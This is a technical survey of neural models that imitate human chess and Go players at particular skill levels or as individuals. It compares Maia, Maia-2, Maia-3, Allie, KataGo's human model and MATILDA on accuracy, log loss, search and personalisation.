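Using a reference from the wrong end of the skill range lowers the score by 3 points for the weakest group and by more than 7 for the strongest. A mid-range reference is much safer. Averaged over the three groups, Maia 1500 scores 51.4%, only 1 point below the 52.4% from choosing the best of the three Maias for each group.

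The size of Maia-2's improvement depends on which original Maia it is compared with. Tang and colleagues report a lead of almost 2 points over Maia 1500, the best single Maia on average, and attribute 73% of it to the new design and 27% to extra data. Against the best original Maia for each group, the lead is 0.8 points, or 0.3 points when Maia-2 is trained on the same source data as the original Maias. Much of the reported lead therefore comes from having one model that adjusts to every level, and less from better predictions at any particular level.

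On a separate set of positions, Maia 1900 had the lowest perplexity of these three Maias for every group, including the weakest, where it scored 4.44 against 5.05 for Maia 1100. The model of much stronger players therefore made better probability forecasts for weak players, even though Maia 1100 more often picked their exact move in the accuracy test. The reason is unclear, but Maia 1900 may have been less overconfident when it was wrong. Maia-2 did better than all three in every group, with 4.30 for the weakest. A developer should therefore check perplexity as well as accuracy before choosing a skill-level reference.

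### Imitating a weak player's moves, but not their knowledge

A model that plays like a beginner may fail to detect what is happening on the board, or it may detect it and play a weak move anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb*, using more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact about the board from the network's internal numbers. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. Their average accuracy was about 96%, and it barely changed when the researchers altered the rating. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in the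 retraining. The network therefore still had the information needed for a strong move when it was imitating a weak player.

Tang and colleagues had found that probes of Maia-2 could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at higher ratings, but their accuracy on a basic fact, such as whether a player could capture the enemy queen, showed no such trend. Maia-2 may represent the same concrete facts at every level and differ mainly in how it weighs them, which would be consistent with both results.

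This limits what a skill-level reference can show an overseer. A good model of 1100-rated players gives their likely moves, but its internal workings may not show what those players notice or which threats an 1100-rated overseer would see coming.

### What accounts for Maia-3's accuracy

Maia-2 treats everyone rated 2000 or more as one group, although the best players are many hundreds of points above that. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, has no categories. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and mixes them in proportion to the rating k:

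e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one. The method comes from Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, who used end points of 500 and 3000 for their chess model, Allie. They point out that learning a separate embedding for every rating would leave few games for each, and that nothing built into the network would place 1500 closer to 1505 than to 2000. Mixing two embeddings solves both problems. Play doesn't have to change at a constant rate as ratings rise, because the rest of the network can still respond to ratings in a non-linear way. Users of the released program, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, can set the player's and opponent's ratings separately.

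On the test set that Zhang and colleagues built from fast Lichess games, Maia-3 scores 57.1%, Maia-2 scores 52.0%, and the original Maia model nearest to the player's rating scores 51.6%. All three have information about the player's rating, so the gaps between their scores don't measure how much that information helps.

Monroe and colleagues tested several smaller versions of Maia-3, and the results help explain most of its 5.1-point lead over Maia-2. Adding game history raised the score of the version with 5 million parameters from 54.0% to 55.4%, and enlarging the network to 79 million parameters raised it to 57.1%. Together, these changes account for 3.1 points. The other 2 points separate Maia-2 from the small Maia-3 without history. About 0.7 of these may come from a new way of representing how squares on the board relate to each other, because the small model with history scored 54.7%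 with a simpler method. That leaves roughly 1.3 points for all the other differences, including the training games, the output layer and the new treatment of ratings. This division is rough because the effect of one change can depend on the others, and Monroe and colleagues did not report a version without ratings.

The test may also have favoured Maia-3, because it uses blitz games, in which players typically have 3 to 5 minutes each, and Maia-3 was trained on blitz. The Maia-2 that Tang and colleagues describe was trained only on slower games. If that version was tested, both the kind of game and the rating scale differed from those in its training. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as using no history, although its designers gave it the last six moves by each player. If it received only the current board in this test, 51.6% is probably too low.

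Better treatment of ratings might matter most for strong players, whom Maia-2 puts in a single category. Maia-3's lead grows with rating, but so does the benefit of a larger network, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the treatment of ratings. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy for weak and intermediate players is close to a ceiling of around 50%, because these players choose moves inconsistently. Strong players are more consistent, but a model needs more chess ability to follow their play. *UniMaia* (2026), whose model takes a written description of the players and the game, also finds that accuracy generally rises with rating.

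If this is right, a good reference for weak players must spread probability over more moves. The odds formula implies that a planner can easily override small differences in reference probability. At the same penalty weight, such a reference may therefore constrain the planner less when it chooses among the moves that weak players commonly choose.

### What a rating leaves out

A skill-level policy is still an average, taken over the people at one level. Let group r make a share W_r of all decisions, and let m_r be the average policy of that group. The extra surprise from expecting the overall average m, instead of each person's own policy, then splits into two parts:

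Σ_i w_i · KL(p_i‖m) = Σ_r W_r · KL(m_r‖m) + Σ_r Σ_{i in r} w_i · KL(p_i‖m_r).

Matching the reference to the right skill level removes the first part, which comes from differences between levels. The second part comes from differences between people at the same level, so even perfect information about ratings can't remove it.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both strong and make half the decisions between them. Beginners make the other half, and all of them exchange with probability 0.10, attack with probability 0.10 and wait with probability 0.80. Predicting decisions from the overall average takes 0.62 more bits per decision than predicting them from each person's own policy. Knowing the player's level removes 0.33 of those bits. The remaining 0.29 bits come entirely from not knowing whether a strong player is Ann or Ben.

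Maia Chess notes that styles vary widely even among players of similar ability, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that better models might reveal new distinctions among players with the same rating. One player may reach 1500 through sharp attacks and another through patient endgames, and their ratings won't show the difference. Training a model further on one person's games can capture such differences.

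A rating measures strength relative to a particular group of opponents, so 1500 on one site may not represent the same strength as 1500 on another. Lichess gives each player a separate rating for each speed of play, and Tang and colleagues note that 1800 in rapid is considerably weaker than 1800 in blitz. The original Maias mixed these scales, so even a narrow rating band contained players of different strengths. Newcomers to Lichess start at 1500, so some players with that rating have not played enough for it to settle.

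A rating also doesn't reflect a player's situation during a game. The same person may play quite differently with 20 seconds left than with 5 minutes. Most of these studies exclude moves made in time trouble, so their models are not a reliable guide to play under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) instead compares a model that uses timing information with an otherwise similar one that does not.

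### Rank and era in Go

The Go engine KataGo has a comparable human model, released in July 2024 according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. It is a single network that users can set to a rank, from 20 kyu for a near-beginner to 9 dan for a top player. In one example position from KataGo's release notes, an early version predicts that a 20-kyu player will just follow the opponent's last move. At 1 dan, it predicts moves that show a sense of good local shape. At 9 dan, the move it predicts as most likely strikes a specific weak point and is one of the best available. These examples show the same idea working in another game, but they are weaker evidence than the chess results because they don't test accuracy.

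The Go model can also imitate professionals from a chosen year, going back to 1800. *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer's announcement, describes a sharp change in the model's predictions between 2017 and 2018 for one opening move, the corner invasion at the 3-3 point. These were the years when AlphaZero and related programs began to influence professional play. The best players before and after the change were all professionals, so rank alone would not explain it. A reference policy built from old games could match the right skill level and still be out of date.

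KataGo's human model normally predicts a move without reading ahead. The release notes compare its output to a top player's first instinct, and warn that the model will be less accurate at predicting high-dan players' moves because those players can calculate what follows.

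## Does a model of human play perform as well as the humans it imitates?

A model can predict people's moves well and still play at a different level from them. A network that imitates experts without looking ahead tends to play worse than they do, because it leaves out their calculation. Models of weak players, however, often play better than the people they learned from.

### Why a model of beginners can beat them

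Maia 1100 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199. Lichess has listed the bot that plays its moves at 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical, the slowest of the three. Another Lichess listing gives 1520 in bullet, 1530 in rapid and 1576 in classical. The lowest of these ratings is more than 230 points above the top of the training range. The exact gap is uncertain, because Maia's training games mixed several rating scales and a bot's rating depends on who chooses to play it.

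*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, attributes the gap to averaging. It compares a game against Maia 1100 to a game against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

Suppose five players reach a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, which is different for each player. The average policy gives the good move a probability of 0.40 and each mistake 0.12. A model that samples from these probabilities plays the good move 40% of the time, like the players. But a model that always plays the most probable move plays the good move every time, so it does better in this position than any of the five players.

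Averaging only removes mistakes that people don't share. If all five players favour the same mistake, the average policy gives it a probability of 0.60. A model that always plays the most probable move then makes that mistake every time, so it does worse than any of the players.

Real players make both predictable and random mistakes. CSSLab (2020) points out that weak play might have been good moves mixed with random blunders, in which case no model could have captured an "1100-rated style". But Maia predicts more than a quarter of terrible blunders exactly, and it still makes these when it plays its most probable move. In the remaining cases, its most probable move is a different one, which is often likely to be better.

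Developers control how strongly a model favours its most probable move with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the model plays each action with probability proportional to

τ(a)^(1/T).

At T = 1, the model samples from the learned probabilities unchanged. As T falls towards zero, it plays the most probable move more often. In the first example, with a different mistake for each player, the good move has a probability of 0.40 at T = 1, 0.69 at T = 0.5 and 0.96 at T = 0.25.

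### When a model can outperform its best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word "transcendence" for cases where a model outperforms every person who contributed to its training data. They show that a perfect imitation can't do this at T = 1. Let R(p) be the average reward from following policy p over some fixed set of situations. Reward is an average over actions, weighted by their probabilities, so the reward of an average policy is the average of the individual rewards:

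R(m) = Σ_i w_i · R(p_i) ≤ max_i R(p_i).

A model that plays the plain average of the humans it imitates can't outperform the best of them, because an average can't exceed its largest member. The proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to have supplied the decision in any given situation. If people mostly supplied decisions in situations they were good at, even the plain average could beat all of them.

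At a low enough temperature, a model can outperform the best individual it imitates. This happens if always choosing the most probable action earns more than that individual does. That is possible when each person is expert in some situations and guesses in others, because the guesses are spread over many actions, so the expert's choice is the most probable. An individual policy can also be stronger than the person it imitates. If someone knows the best action but picks at random 30% of the time, a model trained on their play will play perfectly at a low temperature.

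To test the theory, the researchers trained three chess models, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from 2023. Each model's training data included only players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without being given the board or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

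The gain came mainly from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

*Transcendence* attributes the third model's failure to surpass its players to a lack of diversity in their errors. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, the players' choices were less varied when the rating limit was higher. In a simulation with five artificial experts, the model also beat the best expert only when their errors were diverse and the temperature was low. But the chess evidence for this explanation comes from three models, and the common positions were mostly openings and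 endgames. Alternatively, a small network that isn't given the board position may be unable to get far past a rating of 1500, whoever it learns from.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later distinguished skill denoising from skill selection and skill generalisation. The chess result is a case of denoising, in which errors cancel out. It isn't evidence that an imitation model can find moves that none of the players it learned from could find.

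### Why a model of experts loses to them

Low temperature helps less as the players get stronger. Jacob and colleagues observe that each Maia model is stronger than the one below it, but by much less than the difference between the players the two models imitate. They judge that Maia 1900 plays clearly below its training range even at low temperature, except in bullet games, where people have little time to think. This conflicts with Anderson and colleagues' statement that every Maia plays above its training range. Bot ratings change over time, which may explain some of the disagreement.

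Allie, Zhang and colleagues' chess model, provides a clearer test because it can imitate any rating up to 3000. Its developers had it play blitz on Lichess, set to the level of each opponent. When it sampled moves at T = 1 without searching, it performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, close to their level, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. When it was set to 2500 and always played its most probable move, the latter rose to 2260, still 240 points short. Similarly, in Go, Jacob and colleagues note that imitation models trained on top players' games had not got beyond a middling expert level on Go servers.

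The likely reason is that strong players often notice an attractive move, calculate the replies and reject it. A network trained on their games learns which moves tend to look right to them, but in an unfamiliar position it may not find the reply that makes such a move fail. Averaging doesn't fix this, because the network lacks the same information in every sample it draws.

### Tree search as human-regularised planning

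If the model lacks calculation, a natural remedy is to let it search ahead, but its moves may then stop resembling human ones. Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method in AlphaZero, and set it to stay close to a human reference policy.

The search consists of many playouts, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, a playout takes the move with the highest score,

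Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is the average result so far after move a, τ(a) is the move's probability under the human model, N is the number of playouts through the position, and n(a) is the number that tried this move. The setting c controls the human model's weight. Moves that people are likely to play receive a large bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries them. The planner's final policy π(a) is the share of playouts that began with move a.

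Trying a move lowers its bonus, so the scores even out over time. After many playouts they are all close to some common value α, which means that

Q(a) + (c/√N) · τ(a)/π(a) = α.

Compare this with human-regularised planning using the swapped penalty, which maximises Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(τ‖π). At the best plan, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, and this gives

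Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a) = α.

The two conditions are the same when λ = c/√N. Tree search with a human model is therefore approximately human-regularised planning, a result that Jacob and colleagues take from earlier work by Grill and colleagues. More searching also weakens the penalty, so with four times as many playouts, c has to double to keep λ the same.

Jacob and colleagues added searches of 50 playouts to the original Maias. The table gives move-matching accuracy for two of them, each tested on players from its own training band. It also gives Maia 1900's log loss and its score with search in 1,000 games against the same model without search. The values of λ come from the formula, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1.

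| c | Approximate λ | Maia 1100 accuracy (%) | Maia 1900 accuracy (%) | Maia 1900 log loss (nats) | Maia 1900 score against no search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 51.1 | 53.2 | 1.440 | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 1.429 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 1.422 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 1.418 | 88 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 1.443 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 1.529 | 94 |

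Moderate search makes Maia 1900 both stronger and better at predicting human moves. At c = 2, its accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points and it scores 88% against the version without search, equivalent to a lead of about 350 Elo points. At c = 1, it scores 92% and is still more accurate than without search, but its log loss is no better. For Maia 1100, the best setting adds only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and any search with c at 2 or below makes its predictions worse.

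Search made Maia 1900 much stronger in these games, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test it against people, so the results don't establish that it plays like someone rated 1900 when it uses search.

The Maia team had earlier found that adding search made the model's predictions significantly worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to settings, since the earlier test used those of a standard engine. Their own results support this explanation. With the table's weakest penalty for departing from the human model, search lowers Maia 1100's accuracy by 3.7 points, so the same method can help or harm depending on how closely it follows that model.

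Two further patterns suggest that search helps by modelling players' calculation. It helped more when a Maia model predicted players stronger than those it had learned from. It also helped more in slower games. For players rated 1900 to 1999, the improvement rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points when players had 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. For players in the 1500 band, it rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Some of the slow-game samples were small, but the overall trend is what we would expect if people calculate more when they have more time.

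In Go, Jacob and colleagues trained a network to imitate humans on about 73,000 professional games. Adding search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 57.8% to 58.5%, and with the same search setting it won 88% of games against the network alone. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, search with a penalty for departing from the imitation model scored much higher than that model alone and predicted human moves about as well or better.

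Tree search of this kind doesn't work in Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once, so Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-hedge, which repeats the human-regularised calculation over many rounds, much as Bakhtin and colleagues' method does. It considers up to 30 likely actions for each player, and its final plan is the average over all rounds. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.001, it was about 6% more accurate than search with no human penalty and scored about 5% higher. A human reference can thus make an agent stronger in a game that depends on anticipating other people. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly predict human moves better than imitation did.

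### Searching for as long as a person would think

A search with a fixed number of playouts uses the same amount of computation on every position, whereas people recapture a piece almost at once and spend much longer on a difficult decision. Allie therefore uses the record of a game to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million human games and set the number of playouts in proportion to the predicted thinking time, with an average of 50. The predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the times people took.

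Several versions of Allie played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2318 when it used 50 playouts for every move, and at 2528 when it varied the number of playouts to match how long a human would think. Both versions used the same amount of computation on average, so the gain of about 200 points came from how the search was divided among moves. Across all levels, the average gap between Allie's performance and its opponents' ratings fell from 127 points without search to 49 with human-like thinking time.

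Search helped only at some skill levels. Against opponents rated about 1100, Allie performed at 1134 without search and 1196 when it searched with human-like thinking time, so search took it further from their level. Search improved predictions only for players rated 2300 or above.

Overall accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, although performance against the strongest players rose by almost 400 points. Move-matching accuracy is therefore a poor guide to playing strength. Both versions would play the same move most of the time, but the few moves where they differ can decide the game. In a survey after the games, players still complained of blunders late in the game and long pauses when there was only one sensible move. They knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed.

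### Using an engine to predict the strongest players

Allie judges positions by what it has learned from human results. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, instead used Stockfish, a superhuman engine, to help predict human moves. The system, MATILDA, has Stockfish evaluate the 16 most probable moves from Maia-3. A small network then adjusts the probabilities using those evaluations and other information, such as the time limit. The adjustments are all zero before training, so the system starts with exactly Maia-3's predictions. The evaluations affect a forecast only as far as they help predict what people played.

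MATILDA's log loss was about 0.5% lower than Maia-3's for players rated 2500 to 2800, and the reduction was much larger for players rated above 2800. The table gives the reduction for all games and for blitz alone. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment in which Carlson trained otherwise identical models with and without engine evaluations.

| Players' rating | All games (%) | Blitz only (%) | Due to Stockfish (%) | Due to Leela (%) |
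|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 to 2799 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2800 to 2899 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2900 to 2999 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 3000 and above | 21.9 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 6.6 |

The blitz figures are a fairer comparison because Maia-3 learned only from blitz. Carlson had no engine evaluations for blitz moves by players below 2800, so the small improvement there doesn't show that search is useless at those levels. Jacob and colleagues' results are better evidence about lower levels.

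Besides lacking search, Maia-3 was trained with all games above 2600 treated as a single group, so it had little basis for distinguishing a player rated 2700 from one rated 3200. More data on elite players might have improved the predictions without any engine. In the smaller experiment, though, the model without engine evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so calculation seems to matter more. Carlson cautions that this experiment can't be used to work out how much each factor contributed to the full system's larger gains.

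Engine evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player instead chose the engine's best move, reducing log loss by 41% in those positions. Where players chose a move other than the engine's best, the evaluations made predictions about 4% worse. MATILDA has in effect learned how often elite players find the best move.

Cheating could produce a similar pattern, since a player who secretly uses an engine will choose engine moves. Carlson removed known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. These made up most of the raw data above 3000. Some cheaters may remain, but 91% of the 105 players in that group became easier to predict, so a few accounts don't explain the result.

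Go provides stronger evidence against that explanation. Carlson repeated the experiment with KataGo's human model and evaluations from a KataGo search. The evaluations reduced log loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before superhuman Go programs existed, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. For strong amateurs, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The contrast with amateurs is less certain than the result for professionals, because the search of the amateur games was shallower and evaluated only about a third of the candidate moves.

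### What belongs in the reference

These results affect how a developer should turn a model of human play into a reference policy. At low temperature, the reference describes a player unlike any real one, who shares a group's common misunderstandings but makes none of its individual slips. For example, the Maia 1100 bot is rated around 1500 on Lichess, yet Anderson and colleagues report that it is best at predicting players rated around 1100, so it has many of the habits of players weaker than itself.

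Lowering the temperature also strengthens the penalty for departing from the reference. With τ(a)^(1/T) as the reference, the extra value an action needs to overcome a preference for another grows by a factor of 1/T. With Ann as the reference and λ at 1, the extra value that makes an attack as likely as an exchange rises from about 2.8 to about 11 when T falls from 1 to 0.25. A planner that needs a reference for beginners should therefore use the model's full probabilities, including those for mistakes. Allie's performance of 1134 against opponents rated 1100 suggests that sampling from these probabilities gives about the right level.

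The model's raw probabilities are not enough to imitate experts. Suppose the network gives an attractive but losing move ten times the probability of the only good one, and experts usually calculate far enough to choose the good move. The planner's own search can correct the error only if the good move is worth at least 2.3λ more. Lowering λ would make such corrections easier, but it would also loosen the penalty everywhere, including in positions where the planner's search favours a move that no expert would find. Adding human-like calculation to the reference raises the probability of moves that experts do find, so λ can stay high enough to discourage the others.

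## How closely can a model capture one person, and from how much data?

A person's games can reveal habits that their rating doesn't capture, but a model may need a large number of games to learn those habits. A skill-level model can learn from millions of games, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played even 5,000. Researchers have therefore fitted less and less of the model to each person, from an entire network down to a list of 32 numbers.

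### Retraining a network on one player

The most direct method is fine-tuning, which trains a skill-level model further on one person's games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this separately for 400 Lichess players. Each had played at least 20,000 games and had a steady rating that averaged between 1000 and 2000.

Adjusting every layer of the network worked better than adjusting only some. It made little difference which Maia model the training started from, so the researchers used Maia 1900 even for much weaker players. Starting from random weights was clearly worse, so the personal models still relied on what Maia had learned from everyone else.

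The researchers ignored each side's first five moves. On later moves in games outside the training data, the personal models were on average 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia model closest to each player's rating. The table also includes groups of players with fewer games.

| Games played | Nearest Maia (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 | −3.0 |
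| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0 | 56.7 | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the network learned accidental features of the small sample. Each row describes different people, so the upward trend might be partly due to very frequent players having more settled habits. But the nearest Maia was about equally accurate for every group, so frequent players don't seem to be easier to predict in general.

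McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that personal models predicted their own players' moves better than Maia did, but other players' moves worse, so a general benefit from further training on blitz games doesn't explain the gain. Memorisation doesn't explain it either, because the personal models were still ahead by the 15th move of a game, when only 0.02% of test positions had also occurred in the training games. They were better than Maia at predicting both serious blunders and good moves, so they capture some of the mistakes that a particular person tends to make.

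The personal models also gave better probabilities. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.95 outside the opening, compared with 2.15 for Maia 1900. They also report 0.92 for the personal models in the opening, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so these numbers are probably log losses in bits. Jacob and colleagues report a log loss of 1.44 nats, or about 2.1 bits, for Maia 1900, which supports this reading. If so, personalisation lowers the log loss by 0.20 bits per move, or about 9%. That is roughly a third of the 0.58 bits that using the average policy adds to the log loss in the example of Ann and Ben. On a geometric average, the personal model gives the player's actual move about 15% more probability than Maia 1900 does.

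### One network for thousands of players

Training a separate network for every player takes a lot of computing time, which Omi and colleagues put at about 20 minutes per player on a data-centre processor. Their own method, which shares almost everything between players, took 12 to 13 seconds per player.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of learned numbers, W. An adapter is a correction to that table, built by multiplying two much smaller tables, A and B. Omi and colleagues trained a set of adapters on many players' games and gave each player a different mixture of them:

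W_player = W + (Σ_k α_k · A_k) · (Σ_k α_k · B_k)ᵀ.

The weights α_k, which are positive and add up to 1, make up the player's style vector. In the full version, the network divides each adapter into parts and mixes the parts separately. With 32 adapters in eight parts, a chess player's style vector has 256 numbers, compared with about 16 million parameters in the network before the adapters are added. To add a new player, the researchers freeze everything else and fit only the style vector, typically to 100 games.

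This method came within 1% of the accuracy of separate networks over a wide range of game counts. Across 47,864 chess players, style vectors raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the dataset held 244 million games, or about 5,100 per player, so this gain didn't come from small records. The pooled comparison model also had no ratings as input, so the style vectors supplied information about skill as well as style.

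Accuracy rose 3 points for the 2,000 Rocket League players, who had only 100 games each. But a five-minute Rocket League game contains about 7,500 recorded actions, whereas a chess player makes about 40 decisions in a game, so the number of games is a poor way to compare data needs across activities. Accuracy also varied between people, from 45% to 69% in chess and from 44% to 72% in Rocket League.

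Style vectors can also be blended to create players who don't exist. Omi and colleagues took 100 pairs of a weaker and a stronger chess player and moved gradually from the weaker player's vector to the stronger player's. At each step, they simulated 1,000 games between the blend and the stronger player. The blend's win rate rose roughly linearly to about half.

The researchers also steered styles towards a single feature, such as danger to the king. They took the players whose models scored more than two standard deviations above average on that feature, averaged their vectors and subtracted the population's average vector. Adding the difference to the vectors of 2,000 random players raised that feature and had modest effects on others. A developer could use these techniques to build a reference for a slightly stronger or more cautious Ann. The experiments don't show that Ann would play that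 way if she improved, because the researchers compared the blends with other models, not with people's later games.

### Learning a player from 20 games

Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, starts from Maia-2, whose 11 skill embeddings each describe a whole rating group. The researchers first tried giving each new player a personal embedding and training only that embedding. This added less than half a percentage point of accuracy with 20 games, and little more with 500. Maia-2's training had only required it to distinguish 11 groups, so it had not learned to respond to finer differences.

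Maia4All therefore adds a stage called prototype enrichment. The researchers chose the most active players at each skill level as prototypes, gave each one an embedding and retrained the entire network on their games. This teaches the network to use embeddings that represent individuals. Choosing prototypes from only one part of the skill range gave worse results.

For a new player, the researchers freeze the enriched network and fit only a new embedding. A second network uses the board before and after each of the player's moves to estimate which prototypes the player most resembles. The new embedding starts as a weighted average of the prototypes' embeddings. Matching someone to a known player is easier than predicting their next move, so a few games can be enough for a useful first guess.

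The researchers tested this on 110 players who were not prototypes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Maia-2, personal embedding | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Enriched, starting from rating | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Enriched, starting from prototypes | 53.2 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.7 |

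With 20 games, the full method is 1.8 points more accurate than Maia-2 and lowers perplexity from 4.53 to 4.30, a 3.5% cut in log loss. Prototype matching alone reaches 51.7% accuracy, so most of the gain over Maia-2 comes from fitting the embedding to the player's moves. The embedding's starting point still matters with 500 games, which suggests that the fitted embedding stays fairly close to it.

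Some of the 1.8 points may come from extra training rather than from modeling individuals. Enrichment trained the network further on blitz games from 2023, the same kind of games as in the test, and the Maia-2 baseline didn't have that training. A fairer comparison would train Maia-2 on the same games without identifying the players.

All these methods need records that show who made each move. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) tests a model that does not. The model receives separate episodes, such as games or laps, and assumes only that a single unchanging policy produced each one. It fits a short vector to each episode so that a shared network can predict the actions in it. On data from Formula 1 drivers, it separated individuals better than rival methods did, although its accuracy was still low. It did less well on Lichess players. Kang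 and Narasimhan attribute this to the large number of possible moves, the repetition of openings and the many positions in which several moves are almost equally good.

### MATILDA's 32 numbers

MATILDA, Carlson's system for adjusting Maia-3's predictions, also has an optional style vector of 32 numbers per player. Carlson trained vectors for about 7,000 players, most rated above 2500, while keeping the rest of the system frozen. During training, a shared generic vector sometimes replaced the player's own. The system can therefore predict the same decisions with either vector, and comparing the results isolates the effect of knowing who the player is.

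For players rated above 2500, the personal vectors reduced log loss by 0.41% overall. The reduction was under 0.3% for players rated 2500 to 2800 and between 1.1% and 1.5% for those above 2900. Part of the benefit for the highest-rated players is probably a correction for strength, since Maia-3 distinguishes poorly between ratings above 2600. The share of moves predicted exactly stayed at 62.8%. Carlson interprets style at this level as a preference among reasonable moves that seldom changes which one is most likely.

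The gain was greatest in the opening, at 1.35% over the first few moves. It was also larger for castling and quiet pawn moves than for checks, which fits the idea that much of an expert's recognisable style lies in a prepared repertoire. The personal vector beat the generic one for only 61.5% of players with at least 100 test decisions, so a developer would need to check a personal reference on fresh games before relying on it.

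In a separate experiment, Carlson fitted vectors for 3,922 players rated from 1000 to 2500. The vectors reduced log loss by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250, and the reduction fell steadily to 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Carlson attributes this to weaker players choosing from a wider range of moves, which leaves more room for personal habits.

Another result casts some doubt on that explanation. Carlson averaged the fitted vectors within each 250-point rating band and used these averages for players left out of training. This reduced log loss by 0.81%, even though the averages contained nothing specific to the individual player. The generic vector came from players rated above 2500, so it may fit club players poorly, and the weakest of them worst. Much of the apparent benefit of knowing who the player is at lower ratings could therefore come from a correction shared by everyone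 at the same level.

For the same group of new players, a personal vector fitted without such a head start needed about 60 decisions, or roughly two games, before it stopped raising log loss. Fitting it to a player's first 10 decisions raised log loss by 0.79%, because there was too little to learn from. The vector reduced log loss by 0.29% after 100 decisions and by 0.94% after 500.

### Why the reported gains differ so much

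The table sets the main results side by side. The figures for data are averages or limits where the amount varied between players.

| Study | Fitted to each player | Data per player | Comparison | Gain in accuracy (points) | Cut in log loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | Whole network | At least 20,000 games | Nearest Maia; Maia 1900 for log loss | 4 to 5 | About 9 |
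| Omi and colleagues, chess | 256 numbers | About 5,100 games | Pooled model without ratings | 4.6 | Not reported |
| *Learning to Imitate with Less* | 128 numbers | 20 games | Maia-2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Carlson, above 2500 | 32 numbers | Up to 1,500 decisions for most | Same system, generic vector | Under 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Carlson, 1000 to 2500 | 32 numbers | About 1,200 decisions | Same system, generic vector | Not reported | 1.10 |

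Some of the difference comes from the units, since a gain of 4 percentage points in accuracy and a 0.41% cut in log loss are not on the same scale. But the last column uses one scale throughout, and its largest entry is still more than 20 times its smallest.

Adjusting more of a model's numbers can capture more of a person but requires more data. In a Maia4All experiment with 500 games, adjusting the whole network gave 54.0% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for adjusting the embedding alone. With 20 games, adjusting the embedding alone was slightly better, at 53.2% compared with 53.0%. Carlson used a small vector and about 30 games' worth of decisions for a typical player, so one would expect a small gain.

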